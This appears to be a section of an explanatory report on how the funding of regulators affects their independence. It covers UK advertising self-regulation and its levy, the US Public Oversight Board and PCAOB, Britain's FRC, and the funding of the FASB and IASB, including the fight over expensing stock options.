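Refusal by newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms to carry an advertisement is a stronger sanction, because it then hardly matters whether the advertiser accepts the ruling. Benke (2013), in *Constitutional Issues of European Advertising Self-Regulation*, attributed the efficiency of advertising self-regulation to this role of the media. But he objected that codes against offensive advertising restrict more speech than legislation would, and that the media enforce them as private censors.

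A recent case lends that objection some support. Tax Returned, a company that helps people reclaim overpaid tax, found in February 2024 that Meta had rejected its best-performing advertisement. The company said CAP had reported the advertisement to Meta while presenting itself as the ASA, without giving it a chance to respond. It also said CAP later conceded that the advertisement had never broken the code. In December 2026 the High Court held that CAP had no lawful power to judge advertisements and have them removed (Young, 2026, *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules*).

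The judge warned against making one industry body "rule-maker, interpreter, adjudicator and enforcer". The ASA's own rulings have a firmer legal basis. In 2000, in *Regina ex parte Matthias Rath B v Matthias Rath Ltd*, the High Court held that they were "prescribed by law", which human rights law requires of any restriction on free expression. The safeguards on the ASA's independence also apply to its Council, but when CAP reports an advertisement directly to a platform, no independent majority decides the case. Direct reports presumably cost less than formal investigations, which would make them attractive to a regulator that can spend at most a few hundred pounds on each advertisement it deals with.

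Public authorities can act when publicity and the media's cooperation fail. The ASA refers some advertisers to Trading Standards, the local government service that enforces consumer law and can take offenders to court. Specialist regulators, such as the Gambling Commission and the medicines regulator, act as backstops in their own fields.

Broadcast advertising is regulated more formally. Parliament made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for standards in television and radio advertising. Ofcom then used statutory powers to contract out the code and complaint handling to industry bodies, as the judgment in *R (Animal Defenders International) v Secretary of State* describes. The ASA's broadcast work therefore has statutory backing, even though advertisers can decline to pay the levy that funds it.

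Ofcom seems to take less interest in the funding. In January 2026, someone asked for its letters about the levy with the heads of the ASA, Asbof and Basbof from the previous five years. Ofcom found none, according to its *Communications with ASA, Asbof and Basbof* (2026). The search doesn't show that Ofcom ignored funding altogether, since it has a written agreement with Basbof and the broadcast regulators.

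In the United States, if a company refuses to take part in a case or follow a decision, the National Advertising Division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a taxpayer-funded agency that can sue over deceptive advertising. The FTC does not have to act, but the risk of a federal investigation gives companies a reason to cooperate with the private hearings, which they pay for.

### A busy regulator with uneven results

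The ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements in 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Its work led advertisers or media companies to amend or remove 22,383 advertisements. That total is not a count of formal rulings, and it includes changes that came from the ASA's own monitoring, so dividing it by the number of advertisements complained about would not give a success rate.

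New Zealand's figures show why complaint totals alone are a poor measure. ASA New Zealand's *ASA 2024 Annual Report* recorded 1,312 formal complaints about 206 advertisements. According to StopPress' *ASA releases Annual Report 2025*, the body processed 955 complaints the next year, but they concerned 306 advertisements. Its Complaints Board accepted 124 advertisements for review in 2025, and advertisers amended or removed 95 of them. Advertisers complied with 99% of the board's decisions in 2024.

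British compliance with formal decisions is also high. In the first half of 2025 the ASA enforced 97% of its formal investigations, up from 92% a year earlier, according to ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025*. This is good evidence that the ASA can usually stop an advertisement without a fine. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because an advertiser can obey one ruling and then make a similar claim in its next campaign.

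Surveys of whole categories of advertising give a better idea of how well a regulator deters violations. The ASA collected almost 6,000 online advertisements for alcohol and related products in early 2025 and judged that 96% appeared to follow the alcohol rules. But 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

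Influencers did much worse. The ASA monitored 390 of them on Instagram and TikTok, and only 57% of the advertisements it sampled followed the disclosure rules, while 34% had no disclosure at all. The ASA called this a clear improvement on the 35% compliance it had found in 2021, but the earlier study covered only Instagram, so part of the difference may come from adding TikTok. Many influencers still ignored a simple rule that the ASA had publicised for years. Bad publicity probably worries a brewer more than someone with a few thousand followers.

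Critics also often say that the ASA is too slow. An advertiser can run a misleading campaign for a few weeks, finish it before the ruling and keep the sales. The ASA met its own time limits for 80% of complaints in the first half of 2025, according to Gordons' *ASA publish its mid-year report for 2025* (2025).

The ASA has responded to both delay and weak deterrence by looking for bad advertisements before anyone complains. This work grew from 5% of its resources in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025, while complaints work fell from 67% to 38%. In 2025 an AI system scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements, and staff reviewed those it flagged. The ASA is also using AI to speed up formal investigations. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, wrote that complaints work remained vital and that the ASA must not cut it "too far or too fast".

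Monitoring makes the ASA more likely to catch an offender, but it does not increase the penalty. A company that expects to lose only the remaining weeks of a campaign may still find a misleading claim profitable. Fines would make such claims less profitable, but they would require legal powers and more elaborate procedures. The ASA would then be less inexpensive and informal, and its supporters value both qualities.

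Some politicians no longer want to rely on the ASA for the most harmful products. In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up inquiry, *Gambling Harm* (2026). According to *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising* (Evans, 2026), the committee wanted the Gambling Commission, which already acts as a backstop, to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling advertising.

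### Advertising that bypasses the levy

The levy depends on media agencies to collect it, but many online advertisers don't use an agency. A bakery that spends £500 on Instagram advertisements can buy them directly from Meta. At 0.1% it would owe 50p, but there is no agency invoice to add the charge to. Asbof encourages media companies to collect an equivalent amount on advertising sold without an agency.

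Asbof has tried to keep collecting the levy as advertisers moved online. It extended the levy to internet advertising in August 2004, as Osborne Clarke's *It's official online is no longer new media* reported. Agencies began adding it to paid search advertising in 2010/11, to help fund the ASA's new responsibility for companies' claims on their own websites and social media accounts. Those claims produce no levy because companies don't buy advertising space to make them, but they create a lot of work for the ASA. In the first half of 2025, unpaid advertising made up 84% of the advertisements amended or withdrawn, according to the ASA and CAP mid-year figures.

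Since 2016 some advertisers that buy search ads directly from Google have also been able to pay 0.1%, but they have to opt in. Inertia therefore discourages them from paying, whereas it helps sustain payment of the agencies' levy.

Ofcom estimates that Britain spends more than £40 billion a year on digital advertising (Advanced Television, *Ofcom*, 2026). A 0.1% levy on all of it would raise at least £40 million, over three times the ASA's total income. In 2025 the ASA received £11.1 million from its collectors for all media, which at that rate corresponds to only about £11 billion of advertising. This estimate is rough because the £11.1 million includes mail charged at 0.2% and direct payments from platforms, and the collectors also have other costs. But the gap is far too large for those details to explain. Online advertising accounts for about three-quarters of British advertising spending.

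Large platforms have begun to help fill the gap. Google started contributing in 2020 through the European Advertising Standards Alliance, a network of national regulators, and Meta and TikTok have made annual payments to Asbof since 2021. The ASA received £1.026 million from platforms through the European alliance in 2025, about 8% of its income and more than all its non-levy income in 2024. The platforms' full share must be higher, but it can't be calculated from the published accounts, which combine the payments to Asbof with the levy.

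In 2026 Asbof set up a taskforce to find a permanent funding solution, and Google and Meta provided extra money in the meantime. The ASA's announcement, *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce*, did not give the amount. It described the funding model as "largely unchanged since 1974" and warned that regulation might not keep pace with the market.

The levy was made anonymous so that the ASA would not know who funds it, but the ASA knows that Google and Meta make these contributions and would notice if they stopped. Both companies also sell advertising space to misleading advertisers, and the ASA relies on them to remove offending advertisements. The ASA has been developing principles for what platforms should do to promote and enforce the code, and expected to formalise them in 2026. It was therefore negotiating the platforms' responsibilities while asking them for money. This gives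 the platforms an opportunity to soften the principles, unlike an ordinary advertiser paying £1,000 through an agency, though it does not prove that they did so.

Ofcom's powers limit the platforms' influence in one area, scam advertisements. In July 2026 it published a draft code with nearly 40 measures against them. Once the code takes effect, it will place legal duties on the largest platforms, and they cannot avoid those duties by threatening to withhold money from the ASA.

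Woodford, who runs the industry's trade body, the Advertising Association, called for a ten-year, index-linked funding model in *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry*. A long settlement would make the platforms' contributions more predictable, but the ASA would still depend on a few known payers.

Asbof itself proposes that the big platforms collect a levy from the advertisers that buy from them directly. Meta would add 50p to the bakery's bill, just as an agency adds £1,000 to the supermarket's. This would be better for the ASA's independence because, if Meta kept the names to itself, the ASA would again not know who had paid. The income would also grow with online advertising. But only the platforms can add the charge, and Asbof cannot make them do it.

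## Who pays for the oversight of auditors

American law makes companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors, whereas nobody can make Google or Meta collect an advertising levy. An auditor is an accounting firm that checks a company's accounts and tells shareholders whether the accounts are reliable. Until 2002, American audit firms paid for their overseer through membership dues, and in 2000 they withheld the money for an investigation into themselves.

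### An overseer that lived on dues

In the 1970s Congress learned that American companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. After this and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, a Senate subcommittee held hearings in 1977 on whether the government should regulate accountants. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, proposed self-regulation instead of a new law.

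Firms that audited public companies joined the institute's SEC Practice Section, named after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. By 2001 the section had about 1,200 members, which audited some 17,000 companies. Every three years, each member had to hire another accounting firm to check its procedures, a process called peer review. The Public Oversight Board, which had five part-time members, oversaw the scheme on the public's behalf.

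Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that the early peer reviews had led to major improvements. But he also recalled that John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, had warned in 1978 that people would see the reviews as "mutual back scratching". Reviewers did not look at audits that were under investigation or in litigation, the ones most likely to have gone wrong.

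The Public Oversight Board was formally more independent than IPSO, which negotiates its budget with publishers. Dues from members of the SEC Practice Section funded the board, but it set its own budget and chose its own members, chairman and staff, according to its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Its weakness was that the section, which the audit firms ran, still had to pay the bills.

### The firms stop paying

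An auditor that owns shares in a client has a reason to overlook bad news about it, so SEC rules restrict such investments. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, feared that audit firms had poor systems for enforcing these rules on their own staff, and in December 1999 he asked the Public Oversight Board to investigate. The board agreed. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at one firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness. The board began preparing reviews of the eight largest firms.

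On 3 May 2000 the section's director, Brumbeloe (2000), wrote to the board that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the reviews until the section and the board had decided that the reviews would take place and all parties had agreed on a work plan. This gave the firms a veto over an investigation of themselves. The section also put off the board's request that one firm volunteer to discuss the plan.

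Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, said the decision raised serious questions about the profession's commitment to self-regulation. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary who had served on the board for 17 years, called it the worst incident of his time there.

The section said it had only suspended the money, and the AICPA soon announced that it had fully restored the funding, as the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) reported. But the original reviews never went ahead. In June 2000 the SEC and the five largest firms agreed that the board should do more limited reviews instead.

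The board never managed to do those reviews either. It asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them in mid-January 2002. In those months it also failed to get the firms to sign a confidentiality agreement. By then the board's lack of legal power to demand documents was a bigger obstacle than money. Even if the board had had a guaranteed income, a firm could have delayed a review indefinitely by not answering.

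The profession also limited the board's budget. A panel set up by the board recommended a formal charter to strengthen the board's independence, but objections from the AICPA and the firms held up negotiations for more than a year. The charter that took effect in February 2001 initially capped the board's funding at $5.2 million, though it allowed for more if needed. Bowsher told the Senate that the AICPA and the section had insisted on a cap.

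### Enron and the end of the board

Enron, a large energy company, announced in November 2001 that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years, and it collapsed soon afterwards. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest audit firms and was undergoing a peer review at the time. The reviewers hurriedly extended their work to cover the kinds of transactions that Enron had misreported.

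On 17 January 2002 Harvey Pitt, Levitt's successor at the SEC, announced a plan for a new private regulator of auditors. The SEC had discussed the plan with the profession for some time, and the board had asked unsuccessfully to join the talks. Three days later the board voted unanimously to disband. It compared itself to an auditor who resigns after becoming unable to do the job.

Pitt asked the board to reconsider and said he had meant to strengthen it and make it independent of the AICPA, according to Accountancy Age's *Audit board resigns amid rules shakeup* (2002). The board dissolved itself on 1 May anyway.

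Before it closed, the board told Congress that its replacement should have a basis in law, the power to demand evidence, and funding from public companies instead of auditors. It wrote that the profession should have no control over the funding, so that the profession could not withhold money as it had in May 2000. Congress adopted much of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer, after another huge accounting fraud, this time at the telecoms company WorldCom.

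### The fee in section 109

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

The choice of the first chair suggested that the profession still had some influence over the new regulator. The SEC passed over John Biggs, a former member of the Public Oversight Board who favoured tough regulation. Several Democrats accused Pitt, who had once been a lawyer for the AICPA and the largest audit firms, of trying to block him. Senator Paul Sarbanes, who helped write the act, called on Pitt to resign for appearing to bow to political and industry pressure (PBS (2002)).

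Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a statutory fee on the companies whose accounts its registered firms audit. Section 109 of the act calls it the accounting support fee. Brokers and dealers also pay a part, which the PCAOB calculates separately. A listed company owes nothing if its shares were worth $75 million or less on average during the previous year. For investment companies, such as mutual funds, the threshold is $500 million. The formula for one company's share, which the U.S. Code's *Sec. 7219* sets out, is simple:

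*company's fee = total fee for all companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all paying companies)*

The PCAOB counts only a tenth of an investment company's value, so a fund with $10 billion of assets pays the same fee as a manufacturer worth $1 billion.

In 2026 the companies' part of the fee came to $280.3 million. A company with 0.1% of the combined market value would owe about $280,000, or about $224,000 if its share fell to 0.08%. If every company doubled in value, no company's bill would change, because the formula only divides up a total that the SEC has already approved. Unlike the ASA, which collects more when advertising booms, the regulator therefore doesn't collect more when the stock market rises.

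The PCAOB enforces its fee through auditors, who may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts until they have checked that the company has no overdue fee. A listed company needs that opinion for its annual report. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that urgently needs to file can get one short exception for each bill, and the PCAOB ignores debts under $50. Late payers owe 6% interest. Failure to pay also breaks the law, and the PCAOB can report it to the SEC.

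Most of the PCAOB's income comes from large companies, but this hardly matters. When the PCAOB prepared its first bills, for 2003, the largest 1,000 companies owed about 87% of the total, and nearly 62% of payers owed $1,000 or less, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost*. A large company that dislikes the PCAOB would have to leave the American stock market to escape the fee, which would make little sense to save a few hundred thousand dollars.

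Auditors themselves pay the PCAOB very little. In the PCAOB's *2024 budget*, their registration and annual fees came to $1.3 million, about a third of 1% of planned spending. No audit firm can therefore do what the SEC Practice Section did in 2000. (Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, which is a separate conflict of interest.)

The new regulator also had a much larger budget, $68 million for 2003, which was 13 times the ceiling in the Public Oversight Board's charter. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because firms paid separately for their peer reviews under the old system, while the PCAOB employs its own inspectors. But it gives some idea of how little the profession had been willing to spend on outside oversight.

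### Inspections, fines and a leak

In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 232 firms and 930 audits, according to the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*, a critique by a former PCAOB board member. PCAOB staff reported that in 39% of the audits inspected that year, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. At the American arms of the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The Trusted Professional, a newsletter for New York accountants, also reported a considerable drop across all types of firm.

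Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, and an audit with a deficiency may still have reached the right conclusion, so these rates do not mean that two in five audits were bad. The Cato Institute paper argues that inspectors penalise firms for missing paperwork, and points out that companies now correct their accounts less often than a decade ago, even though the PCAOB had reported rising deficiency rates. This is a fair objection to using the rates to measure audit failure, but a weaker objection to inspections, since companies may correct their accounts less often partly because the PCAOB inspects their auditors.

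The same author complains that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters, such as late forms. But those orders produced only 6% of the penalty money. The PCAOB's largest fine, $25 million in April 2024, was against the Dutch arm of KPMG, one of the world's four largest audit firms, where hundreds of staff had cheated on internal training tests.

KPMG was also involved in the worst scandal in the PCAOB's history. Its American firm had done badly in PCAOB inspections, and it hired people from the regulator. One of them brought a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine in 2015. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG helped the firm obtain more lists. KPMG partners went back over the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the leak to the authorities in 2017. In 2019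 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the lists and over cheating on training exams.

The statutory fee could not have prevented this, because the firm's influence came from the jobs it could offer. Inspectors need to understand audits, and the people who understand them best come from the large firms and may want to return. A regulator can pay its staff well and make them wait before joining a firm they have inspected. Both measures have drawbacks for the regulator, and neither depends on who pays the fee.

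### Did audits improve?

Foreign audit firms with clients on American stock exchanges must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared firms in those countries with firms in countries that admitted the inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspectors gained access, so earlier differences between them are less likely to explain the results.

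Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors instead. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move more when its profits surprise them. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, so the economists could separate its effect from general market changes. They found that share prices did react more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under the PCAOB.

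Some of the improvement probably came from bad auditors leaving. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the act. They judged that these firms were worse than those that stayed, and that the clients got better audits from their new firms.

This evidence is stronger than any for press or advertising regulators, but it concerns inspections with legal force, and no study has separated the effect of the fee from that of the PCAOB's powers. The Public Oversight Board's experience suggests that a regulator needs both a secure budget to pay inspectors and legal powers to obtain documents promptly.

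### Who can cut the fee now

Companies can't withhold the money, but the SEC can reduce it. Each March the PCAOB sends the SEC an outline for the next year, and the SEC responds with guidance. The PCAOB then submits a preliminary budget, the SEC requests changes, the PCAOB adopts a final budget and the SEC votes on it. The 2026 budget process ran from March 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although taxpayers don't fund it. Because of these cuts, the PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, 5.7% of its budget, but it could use the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025.

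Critics thought the SEC was too generous with the PCAOB. One, writing for the Cato Institute, called the fee a tax on public companies that gave the PCAOB an almost unlimited budget, and noted that the budget had grown by 40% in four years. The PCAOB did not have to ask Congress for money each year, as an ordinary agency does, or satisfy its members, as a self-regulator does. The critic wanted the SEC to absorb the PCAOB.

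Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. On 22 May the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year (TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025)). A draft by Senate Republicans would also have stopped the SEC from raising its fees to pay for the extra work (Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025)). The SEC would then have had to inspect auditors with money meant for its other duties.

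A procedural rule saved the PCAOB. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that the provision to eliminate the PCAOB broke the Byrd Rule. The provision would have needed 60 votes, which its supporters did not have (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd Rule wall in Senate* (2025)).

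Prentice (2025) reported for Reuters that in July 2025 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign. In his statement, Atkins said only that he had accepted her offer to resign, but Caroline Crenshaw, the one Democrat left on the commission, called her departure a "compelled resignation" (Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *PCAOB Leadership Changes Highlight Regulatory Shift* (2025)).

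Williams had little protection against removal. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that restriction because it left the president too little control over the PCAOB. The SEC can now remove a member at any time without good cause.

The SEC advertised five seats on the PCAOB when fewer than five were vacant. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that Mark Koziel, who runs the AICPA, called this a clear sign that the remaining members would probably not be there much longer. By July 2026, three of the four board members, including the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had joined since Williams left.

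The SEC also approved a smaller budget.

| Year | Budget, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 384.7 |
| 2025 | 399.7 |
| 2026 | 362.1 |
| 2027 (awaiting SEC approval) | 350.0 |

The 2026 budget cut the chair's salary by 52% and the other members' by 42% (King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). The PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 by the end of the year. The total support fee fell much further than the budget, from about $376 million to $306 million (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*). In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the reduction an initial step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission. He also said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies (King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026).

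Then, in June 2026, the PCAOB proposed to rescind some of the quality control standards it had adopted two years earlier. One of them would have required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represented investors' interests, according to Cohn's (2026) *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

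In November the PCAOB approved a five-year strategy and a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) describes plans to overhaul inspections and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that does financial damage.

It is debatable whether this is capture. Audit firms will welcome some of the changes, but there is no evidence that they arranged them, and an elected government is entitled to change how it regulates. The cuts are also moderate, since $350 million is roughly what the PCAOB planned to spend in 2023, though inflation has made it worth less. Atkins and the former board member would say that someone ought to control a regulator that companies are forced to fund. But the same controls would work just as well for a government that wanted weak audits. The statutory fee moved the power to stop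 payment from the audit firms to the SEC and Congress.

### Britain's voluntary levy

Britain kept a voluntary levy for much longer. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), founded in 1990, began overseeing auditors after Enron. It asked listed companies and other large organisations for an annual payment based on their size, and accountants contributed through their professional bodies. Companies could legally refuse, but from 2004 ministers had the power to make the levy compulsory, which gave companies a reason to keep paying.

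In January 2018 Carillion, a large construction company, collapsed less than a year after its auditor, KPMG, had approved accounts that showed a healthy profit. Members of Parliament accused the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), of being timid. The government asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official who chaired the insurer Legal & General, to review the FRC.

Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) made 83 recommendations. The main one was to replace the FRC with a new regulator that would answer to Parliament and have stronger legal powers. Kingman also wanted a statutory levy to fund it, because he did not think a regulator should rely on voluntary payments from the companies it oversees.

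The government accepted the main proposals and named the new body the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. It consulted on the details in 2021, promised legislation in 2022 and promised a draft bill again in the King's Speech of July 2024. At the end of 2025, seven years after the review, Parliament had not received a bill and the FRC was still overseeing auditors.

The FRC became tougher even without the new law. It replaced its leaders, hired more staff and in 2023 fined KPMG £21 million over the Carillion audits, its largest fine ever. Unlike IPSO, the FRC already had legal powers over the firms it fined, and the firms could not escape those powers by refusing to fund it.

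The FRC had weaker powers over the companies that paid most of the voluntary levy than over auditors. It could discipline a company director who was an accountant, but it had no general power to punish other directors for false accounts. Kingman wanted the regulator to have that power, and the missing bill was supposed to grant it. Without that power, the FRC could not punish some of the directors responsible for Carillion's accounts, while auditors faced large fines for approving them.

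## Who pays the boards that write accounting rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a statutory fee to fund the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), as it did for the PCAOB. FASB is the private body that writes the accounting rules American companies follow, and the SEC enforces them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), its counterpart for much of the rest of the world, still depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Both boards have faced intense pressure over a single rule, so their records give some idea of how much a guaranteed income helps a board resist such pressure.

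### From donations to a fee

Before 2002, FASB was funded by publication sales and contributions. Accounting firms gave most of the contributions and companies gave substantial amounts, but investors, who use the accounts, gave very little, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*. Of the 43 people who had served on FASB by mid-2012, 18 had come directly from accounting firms, as had all but one of its chairmen.

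Since the act, listed companies have funded FASB through an annual fee, divided among them by market value like the PCAOB's fee. Accounting firms pay none of it. The SEC's *FASB Accounting Support Fee* describes the fee's purpose as "an independent, stable source of funding", although the SEC reviews the fee.

FASB stopped taking contributions at the end of 2002, before the SEC had set up the new fee system. Its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, had withdrawn $3.75 million from its reserves that year and withdrew another $1.75 million in January 2003, Accounting Today's *No more donations* reported. Samuel DiPiazza, a trustee of the foundation, thought a legal challenge to the fee was highly likely, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade magazine. DiPiazza was also chief executive of PricewaterhouseCoopers, so the head of one of the largest accounting firms was helping to oversee FASB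 when the firms stopped funding it.

The fee has since proved dependable. About 8,800 companies paid a total of $22.4 million in 2006, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Releases '06 Annual Report*. CFO Dive reported that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of about $4,900 each.

### The fight over stock options

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed in advance. Until the mid-1990s, American companies could usually leave options out of their expenses. The rules counted only an option's intrinsic value, the amount by which the share price exceeded the fixed price, normally measured on the day the company granted the option.

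Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and it gives a manager 100,000 options to buy shares at that price. The options' intrinsic value is zero, so under the intrinsic-value method the company reports no expense. The options still have value because the manager gains if the shares rise and can ignore the options if the shares fall. If a pricing model values them at $6 each, their fair value is $600,000. Under the fair-value method, the company deducts that amount from its profits over the years the manager earns the options.

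FASB proposed to require the fair-value method. Technology companies, many of which paid their staff partly in options, joined other businesses in a letter-writing campaign against the plan. The six largest accounting firms expressed concerns in a joint letter. Bills directing the SEC to reject the rule failed in Congress, but the Senate passed a nearly unanimous resolution urging FASB not to proceed. Levitt, then the SEC's chair, had supported FASB but advised it not to jeopardise its future.

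FASB backed down and issued a rule that encouraged companies to report the expense but let them keep the old method if they disclosed the fair-value cost. Nearly all of them kept it. The Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options* says FASB "retreated tactically" because it feared losing its independence. According to the finance magazine *CFO*, board members and Levitt later regretted the decision.

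The SEC Historical Society attributes FASB's retreat from the rule to hostility in Congress and to Levitt's advice. The accounting firms, which gave most of FASB's contributions, also opposed the rule, but FASB had been willing to propose it while it depended on their money. Board members may have worried privately about losing contributions, but the threat from Congress is enough to explain why they dropped the rule.

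Enron's collapse revived the issue. The company had deducted the cost of stock options on its tax returns but not from the profits it reported to shareholders. A Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record in February 2002 attacked this practice and described how corporations and audit firms had opposed FASB's earlier attempt to change the rules. Senator Peter Fitzgerald said the treatment of options had "contributed to the worst corporate accounting scandals in our nation's history" (The Register, 2004).

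FASB reopened the question after investors, creditors and analysts complained about the old rule. By July 2004, 753 companies had also voluntarily adopted the fair-value method or announced that they would, including 120 in the S&P 500.

Opponents went back to Congress, where Representatives David Dreier and Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to stop the SEC from enforcing a new options rule until it had studied the matter for three years, according to PLANSPONSOR. Half the Democratic presidential candidates supported the bill, but it never became law. In October 2004 FASB delayed the rule by six months, to accounting periods beginning after 15 June 2005, and its spokesman told CFO that this had been "a difficult balancing act". That December the board unanimously required companies to expense options, according to Accounting Today's *FASB stock comp rule ends decade-old debate*.

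| | Mid-1990s | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| FASB's outside funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from accounting firms | Statutory fee on listed companies |
| Opposition in Congress | Nearly unanimous Senate resolution | Bills with support from both parties |
| Companies using fair value | Very few | 753 had adopted it or planned to |
| Recent scandals | None comparable | Enron and WorldCom |
| Result | Expensing optional | Expensing compulsory |

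Because of the new fee, technology companies and accounting firms that disliked the rule could no longer put pressure on the foundation by cancelling their donations. This may have mattered in 2003, because the foundation was already using up its reserves.

But the fee didn't protect FASB from Congress, which could have blocked the rule or abolished the fee. After Enron, politicians found it harder to defend flattering accounts, and hundreds of companies had already accepted expensing, so they had less reason to fight the rule. The scandals also led Congress to create the fee, so FASB's funding and the politics changed at the same time.

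Comparing FASB with the IASB is a rough way to separate the effects of Enron and the fee. The IASB relied on voluntary contributions, some of them from the largest accounting firms, yet it required companies to expense options before FASB did. A guaranteed income was therefore not essential, though the comparison is imperfect because most of the American companies that fought FASB did not use the IASB's rules. Enron probably explains most of the difference between FASB's two attempts to require expensing, and the fee may have made it easier for the board to hold firm.

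### The international board's income

The IASB's accounting standards apply in more than 140 jurisdictions. In 2021 its parent, the IFRS Foundation, set up a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes rules for reporting on climate and other sustainability risks. The foundation accounts for the two boards' income separately. The figures below, in millions of pounds, come from the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*.

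| Source of income in 2025 | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Philanthropies | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| Companies, accounting firms and others | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Licences, publications and other sales | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Total | 28.3 | 37.8 |

All the contributions are voluntary. The money from jurisdictions includes government grants and payments that national bodies collect from companies. Britain, for example, contributes through its business department and through a levy that the Financial Reporting Council organises. Sales, mostly of licences to use the standards, provide 40% of the foundation's income and make it less dependent on donors.

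Seven international accounting firms gave the foundation £3.4 million in 2025, about 9% of all contributions and 5% of total income. The largest four, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, gave $865,652 each. Together these four supplied about 4% of the foundation's income. In 2009 the foundation had expected them to supply nearly a third.

The four firms' full share is larger, because each of their national firms in Canada, Germany and South Korea also gave at least £100,000 through local schemes. Those payments add at least £1.2 million, although the Korean ones covered two years. The four also pay annual licence fees. Even so, the foundation could now survive losing any one firm's funding much more easily than in 2009.

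Accounting firms also influence the rules through their expertise. In 2025 they employed five of the 14 members of the committee that answers questions about applying the standards and can propose narrow amendments. The foundation would probably still want the firms' advice if they stopped donating.

### Free riders and a shrinking budget

A country can adopt the IASB's standards without paying for them. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported in November that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require the standards help to fund the board. Some jurisdictions had reduced or ended their contributions, and inflation had eroded the value of the rest. In 2009 the foundation wanted a funding system with enough pressure to discourage free riding, but it still cannot make anyone contribute.

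The IFRS Foundation lost £1.6 million in 2024, which it blamed on technology spending and lower income than planned (IFRS Foundation, 2025). In November 2025 its managing director, Michel Madelain, warned of a further £5 million loss that year and called for stable, long-term funding to replace voluntary donations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025).

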